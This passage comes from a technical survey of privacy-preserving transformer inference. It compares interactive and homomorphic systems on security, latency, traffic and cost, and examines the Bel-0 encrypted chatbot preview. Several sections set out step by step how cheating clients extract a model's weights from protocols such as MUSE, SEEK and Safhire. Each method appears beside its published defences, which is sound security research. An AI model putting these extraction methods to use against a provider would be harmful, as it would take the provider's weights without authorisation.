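The ciphertexts that carry these shares are safe only if the server also hides how their noise depends on the weights. According to *XONN* (2019), *Gazelle* proposed two ways to do this but implemented neither. Adding noise to hide this dependence would have slowed the encrypted part by a factor of 3 to 3.6. On a small digit classifier, where the encrypted part took 55% of the online time, the online phase would have taken more than twice as long.

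Nimbus and the preprocessing version of NEXUS also send the client the weights, encrypted under the server's key. The security of these ciphertexts relies on ring learning with errors, as does that of the client's encrypted prompt. A client that keeps the ciphertexts could read the weights if someone later broke the encryption.

### A client that cheats

Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues (2021) argue in *MUSE* that providers should expect dishonest clients, because one server has many clients, who have different motives and can easily stay anonymous. *SIMC 2.0* (2022) likewise calls it impractical to assume that thousands of clients will all follow the protocol.

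Muse includes an attack on image classifiers that use ReLU. Suppose a hidden value is −3, which is 97 modulo 100, split into a client share of 40 and a server share of 57. If the client were honest, ReLU would produce shares of 0. The client instead enters 60 as its share.

1. The shares now add up to 117, or 17, which is positive, so ReLU leaves it unchanged.
2. The client receives a fresh share of 17 and subtracts 20 from it.
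3. The two parties now hold shares of −3, as if there had been no ReLU.

The server cannot detect that the client has altered its share, because an altered share looks as random as a correct one. If the client does this at every ReLU, the whole network becomes a linear function, and the client can solve for the weights from its inputs and the scores it gets back. Lehmkuhl and colleagues recovered the weights exactly, with 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best attack that uses only a model's ordinary inputs and outputs. The number of queries grew with the number of parameters, regardless of depth.

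Returning only a class label does not stop such attacks. *SEEK* (Chen and Fan, 2022) describes an attack in which the client first shifts the hidden values until two classes are exactly tied, so that almost any further change breaks the tie. The client then subtracts a number from a hidden value before the ReLU and adds it back afterwards. If the hidden value is 7, subtracting and adding 5 leaves it unchanged, and the tie holds. Subtracting and adding 8 breaks the tie, because the ReLU turns −1 into 0 and the result is 8. The client learns the hidden value by finding the number at which the tie starts to break. It can also force a layer's inputs to zero with large negative shifts and then add numbers of its choice, which lets it recover each layer separately.

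On ResNet-18, SEEK needs fewer than 50 queries per parameter on average, with an average error below 0.03%. That is about half a billion queries for the whole model, which would take 16 years at one query per second. Returning only labels therefore slows the attacker down, although many clients could share the work.

Both attacks target image classifiers. The same shift should work on GELU, because GELU is almost equal to its input when the input is large and positive. Softmax has no range where this is true, so a full attack on a transformer would need another method for softmax.

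Lehmkuhl and colleagues' defence checks the client's shares by attaching an authentication tag to each one. A simple tag is the share multiplied by a secret key, plus a secret mask. If the server's key is 7 and its mask is 15, the tag for the share 40 is 295, or 95 modulo 100. A client that changes its share to 60 must also raise the tag by 7 · 20 = 140, or 40 modulo 100, but it doesn't know the key. Real systems use much larger numbers, so the client can't realistically guess the key.

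Muse's online phase is 1.7 to 2.2 times slower than that of Delphi, the semi-honest system it extends, and uses 1.4 times as much traffic. Most of the extra work is in the preparation, and *CRISP* (Fang, Zheng and Gu, 2026) puts Muse's computation and traffic at about 15 times Delphi's. *SIMC* (Chandran, Gupta and colleagues) later redesigned the nonlinear step and, according to *CRISP*, cut traffic by a factor of more than 28 and computation by a factor of at least four. CRISP reduces total traffic by up to 94% and latency by up to 43% compared with SIMC. It stores each tag in the unused imaginary part of a CKKS slot, so one encrypted multiplication computes both the result and its tag.

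Fang and colleagues also found a weakness in SIMC itself. If an implementer combines it with reusable garbled circuits, a known and seemingly harmless way to save work, a client may be able to read the inputs and outputs of the nonlinear layers.

Systems that protect the weights from clients who deviate from the protocol focus on networks built from ReLU and similar functions. Cheng and colleagues found that two-party transformer systems still lack this protection, so a company that uses BOLT or BumbleBee has to trust its clients to run the protocol correctly.

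A cheating client can also use the shifts to change the model's answers. In *RobPI*, Xue (2026) did this with three to eight times fewer queries than attacks that use only ordinary inputs and outputs. Xue's defence, which adds noise to the hidden values and scores, lowered the attack's success rate by about 92%.

### The noise in a non-interactive reply

In a non-interactive protocol, the client has no intermediate shares to alter. But it holds the secret key and knows exactly what it sent, so it can examine the rest of the reply as well as the answer.

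The earlier ciphertext (81, 23) encrypts 40 under the key 7 with noise 2. If the server multiplies it by a secret weight of 3, it returns (243, 69), which is (43, 69) modulo 100. The client knows that its second number was 23, and 69 = 3 · 23, so it can work out the weight without decrypting. The server can prevent this by adding a fresh encryption of zero to the reply, which makes the second number random.

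The noise still depends on the weights. Suppose the client encrypts two zeros, and the server multiplies them by the secret weights 3 and 2 and adds the results. The answer is 0 whatever the weights are. But if the zeros carried noise of 1 and −2, the decrypted reply contains noise of 3 · 1 + 2 · (−2) = −1. If a second request has noise of 2 and 1, the reply contains 8. The client knows its own noise, so it has two equations,

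$$w_1 - 2w_2 = -1,\qquad 2w_1 + w_2 = 8,$$

and finds the weights 3 and 2. The fresh encryption of zero blurs these numbers a little, but a client can average the blur away over many requests.

Circuit privacy prevents such leaks by requiring that the returned ciphertext reveal nothing about the server's computation except the decrypted result. The server usually achieves this through noise flooding, adding random noise large enough to hide a difference like the one between −1 and 8. In CKKS, where the client cannot round the noise away, flooding makes the answer less precise.

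Kluczniak and Santato, in *On Circuit Private, Multikey and Threshold Approximate Homomorphic Encryption*, gave the first formal analysis of circuit privacy for schemes like CKKS. For $\lambda$ bits of security, the flooding noise must be about $2^{\lambda/2}$ times as large as the error already in the ciphertext. They also proved this is close to the minimum by constructing an efficient attack that works when the noise is appreciably smaller.

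For the usual 128 bits of security, the factor is $2^{64}$, or about $2\times10^{19}$, which is far too large for current encrypted transformers. Zhang and colleagues estimate that one bootstrap in NEXUS adds an error of about 0.00004. Flooding that error would take noise of around $8\times10^{14}$, or about 45 at 40 bits of security, while the reply consists of zeros and a single 1. The server would have to compute at much higher precision to leave room for the noise.

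Kluczniak and Santato show that encrypting the weights under the server's own key as well, in a scheme that computes across several keys, barely helps, because each party's share of the decryption then needs about as much flooding. Some cryptographers had expected this approach to avoid the need for flooding.

NEXUS's security proof does not cover this problem. Its definition of security is strict enough, since it requires a simulator for the client. NEXUS gives one for the preprocessing stage, which works because the client receives weights encrypted under a key it doesn't have. For the whole protocol, NEXUS argues that privacy holds because the parties exchange only ciphertexts. That protects the prompt from the server, but the client has the key to the final reply. Neither circuit privacy nor flooding appears in the proof, so the claim that the client learns only the result is unproven.

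A practical attack would still be much harder than solving the two equations above. In BERT-base, NEXUS bootstraps at 48 points and evaluates many polynomials, so the final noise depends in a complicated way on the weights and many rounding errors. The missing proof is therefore less worrying than the working attacks on interactive protocols.

### Solving for weights from intermediate values

In client refreshing, the client decrypts intermediate values without a mask and can recover a layer's weights with basic algebra. Suppose a layer computes $xW + b$, with the same $W$ as before and a bias $b$, and the client knows neither $W$ nor $b$.

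| Client's input | Value it decrypts | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (4, 1) | $b$ = (4, 1) |
| (1, 0) | (6, 6) | first row of $W$ is (2, 5) |
| (0, 1) | (5, 4) | second row of $W$ is (1, 3) |

Recovering the weights of a layer with $d$ inputs takes $d+1$ queries. The client doesn't need to choose special inputs, because any sufficiently varied set gives enough equations. Fang and colleagues used ordinary linear regression to recover the weights of one layer of a small image classifier with a mean squared error below 0.0001.

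The client computes the nonlinear functions itself, so they don't make extraction hard, as they do when a client sees only the final output. In the DNAGPT design, a client could replace the GELU outputs with vectors it chooses and see the effect when it refreshes the hidden state after the block. The second feed-forward matrix has 3,072 rows, and a 103-token prompt reveals 103 of them per run, so the client would need 30 runs plus one for comparison. At 1.86 hours per run, that is less than three days. The client could attack most of the other blocks in the same runs, because it also re-encrypts the state each one starts from.

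*Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) describes Safhire, which shuffles each layer's output to prevent this. ReLU acts on each number separately, so the server can undo the shuffle afterwards. In the example without the bias, the client might see (5, 2) instead of (2, 5), and would know the row's weights but not their order.

*Shuffling is Not Enough* (Kim and Lee, 2026) shows that this is still a serious leak. The client can remove the encryption noise by rounding, because correct decryption requires the noise to stay below half the gap between neighbouring values. Safhire's designers had argued that this noise adds to the protection. Kim and Lee recovered the sorted weights of all 21 convolutional layers of an encrypted ResNet-20 without error, using 5,712 queries. In an unencrypted simulation, the same method worked on the 37 linear layers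 of a vision transformer, ViT-B/16.

Sorted weights identify a model, though they are not a working copy of it. Kim and Lee used them to tell apart every pair among 20 separately trained copies of ResNet-20 and to correctly match 15 fine-tuned models to their parents. They also trained an imitation model, and the leaked statistics raised its accuracy by up to 3.1 percentage points.

In Kim and Lee's experiments, adding noise hid the weights only when it also sharply reduced the model's accuracy. With noise at 100 times the limit for correct decryption, they still identified all 20 models, and accuracy stayed at 82.2%. At 1,000 times the limit, they identified only one, but accuracy fell to 59.0%.

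### What the answers give away

No protocol hides the answers themselves. How much they reveal about the weights depends on whether the client gets scores or just a token.

A language model computes its scores by multiplying a hidden vector by an output matrix. If the hidden vector had only one number and the matrix were (2, 5, 1), every set of scores would be a multiple of (2, 5, 1), such as (4, 10, 2). A client that saw a few of them would know the matrix up to a scale factor. Llama 3 8B turns 4,096 hidden numbers into 128,256 scores. After about 4,100 sets of scores, a client can work out the hidden width and the output matrix, except for an unknown mixing of its 4,096 dimensions. Current encrypted systems take 1.6 to 8 minutes per token, so collecting that many sets would take about 4.5 to 23 days.

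GPT-2 uses the same matrix for both the embedding and the output, so a client that looks up its own embeddings already has the output matrix.

A single token reveals much less, at most 17 bits, because it shows only which of the 128,256 scores was highest. Zhang and colleagues give this as a reason for computing the argmax under encryption. They are mainly concerned with membership inference, in which an attacker uses a model's probabilities to work out whether a particular text was in its training data.

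Older extraction attacks on ordinary services confirm that scores help the attacker. According to Chen and Fan, attacks that solved for a network's parameters from its scores reached a depth of four layers, using about 200 queries per parameter. With labels alone, attackers could directly recover the parameters of single-layer models only. But an attacker who only wants an imitation can train a substitute on the target's labels alone, at any depth and with fewer than one query per parameter.

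Private inference can make it easier for a client to extract a model's weights from its ordinary outputs. Standard attacks rely on the sharp bends that ReLU creates, which smooth functions like GELU lack. But numbers in interactive protocols can wrap around. In arithmetic modulo 100, for example, a hidden value that rises from 49 to 50 is read as −50, so the output jumps. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used such jumps to recover all the parameters of small image classifiers with smooth activations.

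A client that does its own embedding lookup can also send vectors that do not correspond to any token. An ordinary service accepts only text, but an encrypted one cannot check what is inside the ciphertext. An attacker can therefore vary the input in tiny steps to find the point where the model's chosen token changes. The server can still count a client's requests and limit or charge for them.

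## Measured time, traffic and money

The time from a client's request to its answer is roughly

$$T \approx C + R\,t + \frac{V}{B},$$

where $C$ is the computing time, $R$ the number of rounds, $t$ the round-trip delay, $V$ the traffic and $B$ the bandwidth. This is only a rough guide, because a good implementation can compute while it sends. For a non-interactive protocol, nearly all of the time is $C$, while for an interactive one, the other two terms usually dominate. Many disagreements between published comparisons come down to which network the researchers chose.

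### A worked example on a slow connection

For BERT-base with a 128-token prompt, BOLT needs 10,509 rounds and 59.61 gigabytes of traffic. On a connection that carries 100 megabits (12.5 megabytes) per second with an 80-millisecond round trip, sending the data takes about 4,770 seconds, and waiting adds about 840 seconds if every round takes a full round trip. NEXUS sends 164 megabytes, which takes 13 seconds on the same connection, and its single round trip adds 0.08 seconds.

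For BOLT, this calculation gives over 5,600 seconds before any computing, but a real run on such a connection took 3,139 seconds. The 59.61 gigabytes include traffic in both directions, and a 100-megabit line usually carries 100 megabits per second each way at once. If the traffic splits evenly, sending it takes only about 2,385 seconds. BOLT's times on other connections fit this explanation, since doubling the bandwidth at the same delay saved 1,190 seconds, almost exactly half of 2,385.

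The waiting time is also shorter than 840 seconds, because BOLT counts each direction as a separate round. Cutting the round-trip delay from 80 to 40 milliseconds should save 420 seconds if each round takes a full round trip and 210 seconds if it takes half. The measured saving was 284 seconds at 100 megabits per second and 386 seconds at 200.

Test networks with the same nominal speed and delay can therefore differ by a factor of two in practice. In the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, BOLT took 122.7 minutes on a connection with the same nominal figures, rather than 52 minutes. The longer time is closer to what the formula gives if the two directions share the 100 megabits per second.

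### NEXUS against the interactive systems

Zhang and colleagues compared NEXUS with interactive systems one function at a time. The table covers all 12 layers of BERT-base. The local network carries 3 gigabits per second with a 0.8-millisecond round trip, and the wide-area network is the slow connection from the example. The last row for each function shows NEXUS on four Nvidia A100 GPUs, and the other rows show runs on 32 CPU threads.

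| Function | System | Traffic (GB) | Local network (s) | Wide-area network (s) | Price ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | Iron | 93.3 | 126 | 4,118 | 8.453 |
| | BOLT | 17.2 | 14 | 774 | 1.554 |
| | BumbleBee | 3.3 | 24 | 338 | 0.308 |
| | NEXUS | 0 | 44 | 44 | 0.020 |
| | NEXUS, GPUs | 0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.003 |
| Softmax | Iron | 42.1 | 60 | 1,900 | 3.816 |
| | BOLT | 16.9 | 16 | 775 | 1.528 |
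| | BumbleBee | 1.7 | 23 | 241 | 0.170 |
| | NEXUS | 0 | 47 | 47 | 0.019 |
| | NEXUS, GPUs | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.002 |
| Normalization | Iron | 20.4 | 16 | 1,158 | 1.843 |
| | BOLT | 14.0 | 14 | 914 | 1.266 |
| | NEXUS | 0 | 32 | 32 | 0.013 |
| | NEXUS, GPUs | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.003 |
| Argmax | Phoenix | 0 | 3,004 | 3,004 | 1.252 |
| | NEXUS | 0 | 54 | 54 | 0.023 |
| | NEXUS, GPUs | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.004 |

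(Phoenix is an earlier homomorphic system that compares the scores one after another.)

On the local network, BOLT computes GELU in 14 seconds and BumbleBee in 24, while NEXUS takes 44 seconds on a CPU. The three protocols rank in the same order for Softmax and normalization. On the wide-area network, NEXUS is 5 to 29 times as fast as BOLT and BumbleBee.

Some of the wide-area times look too short for the traffic. BOLT's GELU sends 17.2 gigabytes, which should take 1,376 seconds, but the table gives 774. The times match BOLT's own published breakdown, so they are not misprints. Splitting the traffic evenly between the two directions again accounts for the time. Sending then takes 688 seconds and BOLT's 88 rounds per layer add about 84, for a total of 772. The local-network time of 14 seconds still looks too short, because 8.6 gigabytes each way should take 23 seconds at 3 gigabits per second.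 The link was probably faster than its nominal speed, but even 23 seconds is only about half of NEXUS's 44.

The table also understates NEXUS's time relative to BOLT's, because NEXUS's times are averages over a batch while BOLT's are for one input, and because the rows leave out bootstrapping, which takes up most of NEXUS's total. For the whole model, BOLT took 185 seconds on the local network and NEXUS took 857 on a CPU. On the slow connection, NEXUS was 3.6 times as fast as BOLT. The formula gives equal times at roughly 350 megabits per second if the delay is negligible, and at about a gigabit per second with a 40-millisecond round trip.

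The 42.3-fold GPU speedup in NEXUS's abstract appears to come from comparing NEXUS on four GPUs with BumbleBee on a CPU over the slow connection. NEXUS's GPU version is 23 times as fast as its own CPU version.

### What the headline times leave out

NEXUS takes 37.34 seconds of GPU time per input, averaged over a batch of 32. The whole batch takes about 20 minutes, so a hospital summarizing a single clinical note would wait that long. Another passage in the paper gives the batch size as 128, which would make the wait about 80 minutes. The 37.34-second figure is also a sum of separately timed parts and, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues object, omits the conversions between data layouts. For Llama 3 8B, NEXUS's 51.84 seconds and MOAI's 224.53 seconds are both for prompts of eight tokens, about half a sentence.

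The Themis measurement is much closer to what a user would experience. Fan and colleagues ran all 32 layers of Llama 3 8B in sequence on a 128-token prompt, which took 366.4 seconds on one Nvidia H100. The THOR version took 1,651.9 seconds on the same hardware. Neither time includes the client's work.

The time to send the request is also missing. A 128-token prompt for Llama 3 8B has 524,288 numbers, which fill 16 ciphertexts of 32,768 slots. Each ciphertext is about a megabyte for every prime factor in its modulus, so the request could be tens to hundreds of megabytes. Sending it over the slow connection takes between a few seconds and a minute. Huang and colleagues put the evaluation keys at several gigabytes. Each gigabyte takes 80 seconds to upload at 100 megabits per second, but the client uploads the keys only once.

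Headline times for interactive systems often leave out the offline phase, as Mosformer's do. Cheng and colleagues report that two older three-server systems, PUMA and Ditto, take around 20 seconds per token on GPT-2 base. Li and colleagues report in their abstract that Nimbus, a two-party system that needs a powerful client, runs at 2.7 to 4.7 times BumbleBee's speed, but their introduction gives a figure of up to 5.9 times.

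### Faster software for the same algorithms

The largest recent gain for non-interactive inference came from software. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that takes a CKKS program, measures how long its parts take on a given machine, and searches for the fastest way to divide them among several GPUs. It can give whole ciphertexts to different GPUs. It can also split a single ciphertext by the prime factors of its modulus, but then the GPUs must exchange data at every key switch.

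You et al. ran THOR's published BERT-base program on one A100 in 24.6 seconds, while THOR reported 602 seconds on the same type of GPU. The program takes about 62 seconds in Cerium, a rival framework. Because the algorithm is the same, the 24-fold difference means that older timings of homomorphic systems reflect the quality of the GPU code at least as much as the protocol. It also weakens the finding that EncFormer, a hybrid, beat THOR by a factor of 3.5, even though Zhu et al. ran both on the same library.

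Adding GPUs helps less. Eight H100s cut the time from 15.0 to 4.94 seconds, a threefold speedup. A single bootstrap is hard to split across GPUs. It ran only 1.63 times as fast on eight H100s, and the planner used only one of eight consumer RTX 4090s, which have slower links between them. Giving each GPU its own bootstraps works better, as long as there are enough to keep every GPU busy.

For Llama, You and colleagues rebuilt the design from *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026). Their version processed 128 encrypted tokens with Llama 3 8B in 94.5 seconds on one H100, about a quarter of Themis's time, and in 25.3 seconds on eight. In January 2026, Park and colleagues had cited 295 seconds as a recent result on eight H100s. All these times cover only processing the prompt, not generating text.

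Park and colleagues ran Llama 2 7B on a 4,096-token input, with only the last 128 tokens encrypted, in 85 seconds on eight RTX 4090s. Each output token took another 33 seconds. The server processes the public tokens and stores their keys and values without encryption, and the encrypted tokens then attend to both parts. Because the server can read everything except those 128 tokens, this would suit a hospital that sends a long published guideline followed by a few confidential lines about a patient, but not one that sends ten pages of confidential history.

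The table collects systems published or measured in 2025 and 2026. Where an entry has two times, the first is for a fast network and the second for a slow one. Zhu and colleagues used one-gigabit and 100-megabit connections for BumbleBee, BLB and EncFormer. For CrypTen and SIGMA, the fast network is a local one at one gigabyte per second, and the slow one is a wide-area network at 70 megabytes per second with a 70-millisecond round trip. Huang and colleagues ran an optimized version of CrypTen, a general MPC library. Both of these times include the offline phase. The times for non-interactive systems don't include network time.

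| System | Model and prompt | Hardware | Batch | Seconds per input | Traffic (GB) | Rounds | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BumbleBee | BERT-base, 128 tokens | GPU | 1 | 260 / 1,280 | 5.8 | – | – |
| BLB | BERT-base, 128 | GPU | 1 | 150 / 790 | 3.0 | – | – |
| EncFormer | BERT-base, 128 | GPU | 1 | 130 / 530 | 2.2 without conversions | 7 per block without conversions | – |
| CrypTen | BERT-base, 128 | one A6000 per party | 1 | 9.1 / 243 | about 4 | about 2,500 | 4 GB GPU |
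| SIGMA | BERT-base, 128 | one A6000 per party | 1 | 24 / 301 | about 18.5 | about 450 | 1.8 GB GPU, 18.9 GB main |
| NEXUS | BERT-base, 128 | four A100s | 32 | 37.3 | 0.16 | 1 | 112 GB GPU (estimate) |
| MOAI | BERT-base, 128 | one H200 | 256 | 141 | – | 1 | – |
| THOR in TurboFHE | BERT-base, 128 | one H100 | 1 | 15.0 | – | 1 | – |
| THOR in TurboFHE | BERT-base, 128 | eight H100s | 1 | 4.9 | – | 1 | – |
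| Themis | Llama 3 8B, 128 | one H100 | 1 | 366 | – | 1 | 63 GB GPU |
| Park's design in TurboFHE | Llama 3 8B, 128 | one H100 | 1 | 94.5 | – | 1 | – |
| Park's design in TurboFHE | Llama 3 8B, 128 | eight H100s | 1 | 25.3 | – | 1 | – |
| Park's design | Llama 2 7B, 4,096 (128 encrypted) | eight RTX 4090s | 1 | 85 | – | 1 | – |

### Where the faster design changes

Huang and colleagues tested both families on the same type of GPU, which makes theirs the fairest comparison so far. They timed one BERT-base input of 128 tokens in CrypTen and SIGMA under five network conditions.

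| Bandwidth, round trip | CrypTen (s) | SIGMA (s) | SIGMA with its keys in place (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 GB/s, 0.02 ms | 5.3 | 5.9 | 1.3 |
| 1 GB/s, 0.02 ms | 9.1 | 24 | 2.3 |
| 50 GB/s, 70 ms | 183 | 38 | 33 |
| 1 GB/s, 70 ms | 187 | 55 | 34 |
| 70 MB/s, 70 ms | 243 | 301 | 47 |

The formula reproduces the CrypTen column to within two percent if CrypTen needs 5.2 seconds of computing, about 2,500 round trips and about 4 gigabytes of traffic. A close fit is expected, because Huang and colleagues calculated the network time from measured rounds and message sizes rather than timing a real long-distance connection. The larger table's figures for SIGMA's rounds and traffic come from fitting the formula in the same way.

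For homomorphic encryption, Huang and colleagues used NEXUS and estimated a time of 149 seconds on every network. BERT-base did not fit on their GPU, so they extrapolated the time for the largest layer from a smaller one. Four GPUs running for 37.34 seconds each also use about 149 GPU-seconds, so the estimate may reflect NEXUS's average time per input in a batch rather than the time for a single input. At 149 seconds, the non-interactive design was faster only on the slowest network, and only if SIGMA's keys had not been generated in advance.

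TurboFHE changes that result because it takes 24.6 seconds on an A100 and 15.0 on an H100, less than every wide-area time in the table, including SIGMA's with its keys in place. At one gigabyte per second, CrypTen is now faster than TurboFHE on the A100 only when the round trip is shorter than about 6 milliseconds, or about 2 for the H100. With its keys in place, SIGMA is faster up to about 49 and 28 milliseconds, respectively. Faster GPUs would help the interactive systems too, but they could save CrypTen at most its 5.2 seconds of computing.

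Large batches favour the interactive systems because a thousand inputs can share the same rounds. On the fastest wide-area network, going from one input to 128 raised CrypTen's throughput 51-fold. With 128 inputs, at one gigabyte per second and a 70-millisecond round trip, CrypTen takes about 7 seconds per input, half of TurboFHE's time on an H100, although CrypTen uses two GPUs. Their times are equal at roughly 350 megabytes per second. Because the whole batch takes 15 minutes, batching is useful for processing a hospital's archive overnight but doesn't help a doctor waiting for one summary.

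Longer prompts also favour the interactive systems. Huang and colleagues tested up to 512 tokens and found that homomorphic encryption slowed down the most as prompts grew, provided the interactive protocols skipped the maximum before Softmax, as NEXUS does. They also estimate that a layer too large for GPU memory can run up to 30 times slower, because it has to move back and forth to main memory.

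### Price per inference

Zhang and colleagues used Amazon's 2024 prices of $0.09 per gigabyte of traffic, $1.36 per hour for a 32-thread CPU and $1.29 per hour for an A100. At these rates, BOLT's traffic for one BERT-base inference costs $5.36, and CPU time adds seven cents, for their reported total of $5.44. On the same basis, NEXUS costs about five cents on GPUs, plus about 1.5 cents for traffic.

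The $5.44 may overstate the cost of traffic, because cloud providers usually charge only for data that leaves their network, which might be just half of the total. It also understates the cost of machine time, because the seven cents cover only the 185 seconds that BOLT needs on a local network. On the slow connection, the run occupies a machine on each side for 52 minutes, at about $1.19 per machine.

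One gigabyte of traffic costs as much as 251 seconds on an A100. THOR's non-interactive run of BERT-base took 602 seconds and cost about 22 cents, roughly the same as EncFormer's traffic alone, which cost 20 to 28 cents depending on whether the conversions are included. TurboFHE takes 24.6 seconds, which costs less than one cent of GPU time. Adding 1.5 cents for a request as large as NEXUS's brings the total to about 2.4 cents. An interactive protocol would have to send less than about 270 megabytes to match that, and the hybrid with the least traffic sends around ten times as much.

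Huang and colleagues point out that when the provider pays by the gigabyte, the price depends mainly on traffic volume and hardly on network speed. They found CrypTen sometimes cheaper than homomorphic encryption, but they were comparing it with NEXUS, which takes 149 seconds, or 15 cents at their GPU price. On a private high-speed line at $0.02 per gigabyte, CrypTen's 4 gigabytes cost 8 cents before the fee for the line itself. That is less than NEXUS's 15 cents but more than TurboFHE's 2.4 cents.

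Network speed determines the price only when traffic is free, for example between two organizations in one data centre. The only cost is then the two GPUs, including the time they spend waiting. If an A6000 costs the same per hour as an A100 and there is almost no network delay, CrypTen is cheaper than TurboFHE on one A100 above about 4.5 gigabits per second. At 8 gigabits per second, a round trip of little more than a millisecond eliminates the saving. Huang and colleagues treat such local networks as an optimistic case for MPC.

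The ranking by energy was different in their measurements. CrypTen used the least energy and homomorphic encryption used the most on nearly every network, though faster software has probably narrowed that gap since. For small models on wide-area networks, up to half of CrypTen's energy went to processors that were waiting for messages.

The non-interactive design is still expensive for larger models. With Park and colleagues' design in TurboFHE, processing a 128-token prompt with Llama 3 8B takes 156.7 seconds on one A100 and costs about 5.6 cents, before the model generates any output. Eight A100s cut the time to 41.2 seconds but raise the cost to nearly 12 cents, because the GPUs are idle much of the time, waiting for one another.

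## Running non-interactive inference as a hosted service

Companies that host language models already take short requests from phones and browsers and do the computing on their own GPUs. Non-interactive inference keeps this arrangement, because the client only encrypts the prompt and decrypts the answer. An interactive protocol would require each customer's device to take part in the computation at every layer for every token.

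### What moves to the provider

With non-interactive inference, a phone can lose its connection without disturbing the computation once its request has reached the server. In BOLT, which is interactive, the phone would have to take part in 10,509 rounds for one pass through BERT-base and do much of the arithmetic, and every interruption would also halt the server. With non-interactive inference, the phone can stay offline until the end only if the server also picks the tokens.

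The provider's GPUs also never wait for a customer. The provider can queue encrypted requests, run them at night or move them to another machine. An interactive server has to keep a request's data in memory while it waits for the client's next message, so a slow connection keeps that memory in use for longer.

In non-interactive inference, the provider does nearly all the computation. An interactive client contributes processor time and network traffic and must stay online. The non-interactive design replaces these with GPU time, whose cost the provider must recover through its price. This saves money for BERT-base, where the fastest homomorphic software uses about a cent of GPU time, while traffic for the hybrid protocol with the least traffic costs 20 cents or more. The GPU bill rises steeply for larger models.

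The imbalance between client and server work also makes a service easier to attack. Anyone can encrypt thousands of meaningless prompts with little effort, and each one keeps the provider's GPUs busy for as long as a real request would. The server cannot detect that an encrypted prompt is meaningless, so the provider has to rely on accounts, request limits and payment in advance.

Hosting also keeps the weights on the server, as do two-party interactive protocols such as BumbleBee. The non-interactive design protects them better mainly because a dishonest client has no intermediate shares to alter, although the design comes without a proof that the noise in the reply hides the weights.

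### Bel-0

On 30 November 2026, Belfort, a company that grew out of a cryptography lab at KU Leuven, opened a hosted service of this kind to the public. Its research preview, Bel-0, runs Llama 3.1 8B on eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, and anyone can try it in a browser. *Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model keeps its original weights and that the server chooses each next token under encryption. The client therefore does nothing between sending the prompt and decrypting the answer.

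Earlier in 2026, Lim and colleagues still described fully private text generation as an open challenge. They wanted a single system to combine an encrypted KV cache, encrypted token selection and an encrypted embedding lookup. AR-HE combines all three, but Kanpak and Unat tested it on smaller models with random weights. Bel-0 combines them with a trained model that produces useful text.

The launch announcement by Belfort's chief executive, *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (De Poorter, 2026), gives a speed of about two tokens per second, with the first token arriving within five seconds. Belfort's *Current limitations* gives 1.7 tokens per second, at which a 100-token answer takes about a minute. Published research systems needed between 1.6 and 8 minutes per token for Llama 3 8B, but they ran on a single, older GPU.

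A request adds about 0.5 megabytes of traffic, nearly all of it the encrypted prompt. Sending a 100-token answer one token at a time adds about 9 kilobytes per token and brings the total to 1.4 megabytes, which is small even for a phone. The embeddings of a 128-token prompt would fill 16 ciphertexts of 32,768 slots, but Bel-0's prompt evidently fits into one, because Belfort lists splitting the prompt across several ciphertexts as future work. So the client presumably encrypts the token numbers and leaves the embedding lookup to the server, which also saves the browser from downloading the embedding table, about a gigabyte at two bytes per weight.

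The preview accepts prompts of up to 128 tokens, and the prompt and answer together can have at most 513. The server keeps no history, so it handles a follow-up question without the earlier exchange. According to Belfort, supporting a longer context would require splitting both the prompt and the KV cache across several ciphertexts, changing the attention step to match, and choosing the numerical precision again.

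Belfort suggests using Bel-0 for jobs where speed matters less than privacy, such as classifying documents or summarizing records overnight. At about a minute per 100-token answer, the eight GPUs could handle about 450 requests in eight hours. But the 128-token limit is roughly a hundred words, so a hospital would have to cut a patient's history into pieces of that size and have each one summarized separately.

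The same hardware does far more without encryption. *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026), from the research institute imec, reports a combined 170 tokens per second for 16 users running coding agents on eight rented B200s. That is a hundred times Bel-0's speed, with a much larger model. The model, GLM-5.2, solved as many of the coding tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.8. A hospital that can afford eight B200s and has enough work for them would be better off running such a model on its own premises. Encrypted hosting has to attract customers who cannot buy the hardware or would leave it idle most of the day.

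### One secret key for every visitor

All users of Belfort's public preview share one secret key, and Belfort has published the seed from which anyone can generate it. Anyone who obtains a preview ciphertext can therefore decrypt it. In the launch announcement, De Poorter states that "only the user holds the key" and that neither Belfort nor the cloud provider can see the answer, but neither claim is true of the preview.

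The ordinary encryption of a web connection still keeps outsiders from collecting the ciphertexts in transit, so the party best placed to read the prompts is Belfort itself, which receives all of them and knows the key. The 128-bit security level that Belfort states for its own encryption does not protect the prompts from anyone who has the key. Belfort's front page inaccurately promises that "only you can read the answer", but it also warns visitors not to submit real sensitive data.

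The public preview uses one secret key for everybody to save storage, since Bel-0's evaluation keys take up about 45 gigabytes for each secret key. Testers have already run Bel-0 with their own keys, and Belfort plans to give each user or organization a separate key, generated on the customer's device, in future releases. For now, the preview shows that the server can compute on ciphertexts at this speed, but gives its visitors no privacy from the operator.

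Even with individual keys, customers would have to trust the client software, which sees the prompt before encryption and holds the secret key. This matters most in a browser, where the provider supplies the code at each visit and could read one customer's prompts by sending that customer a script that copies the key. A program that the customer installs once, from source code that outsiders have checked, would make this much harder, but it would lose some of the convenience that makes hosting attractive.

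### Storing and sending 45 gigabytes of keys

The one-time upload of 45 gigabytes takes an hour at 100 megabits per second and equals the traffic of 90,000 Bel-0 requests. An office can do this overnight, but it is a serious obstacle for a phone on a mobile plan. Someone with only a few questions may use less traffic with an interactive protocol. BLB, one of the hybrids, sends 3 gigabytes for a BERT-base input, so it reaches 45 gigabytes after 15 inputs. With a model as large as Llama, a hybrid would send much more per pass and reach that total sooner.

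The keys take up so much space partly because each rotation distance needs its own key. Storing fewer keys saves memory. With 15 keys, for shifts by 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 16,384, the server can build any rotation of 32,768 slots. For example, it can combine shifts by 4 and 1 to make a shift by 5. But a rotation can then need up to 15 key switches instead of one, and key switches are the slow step.

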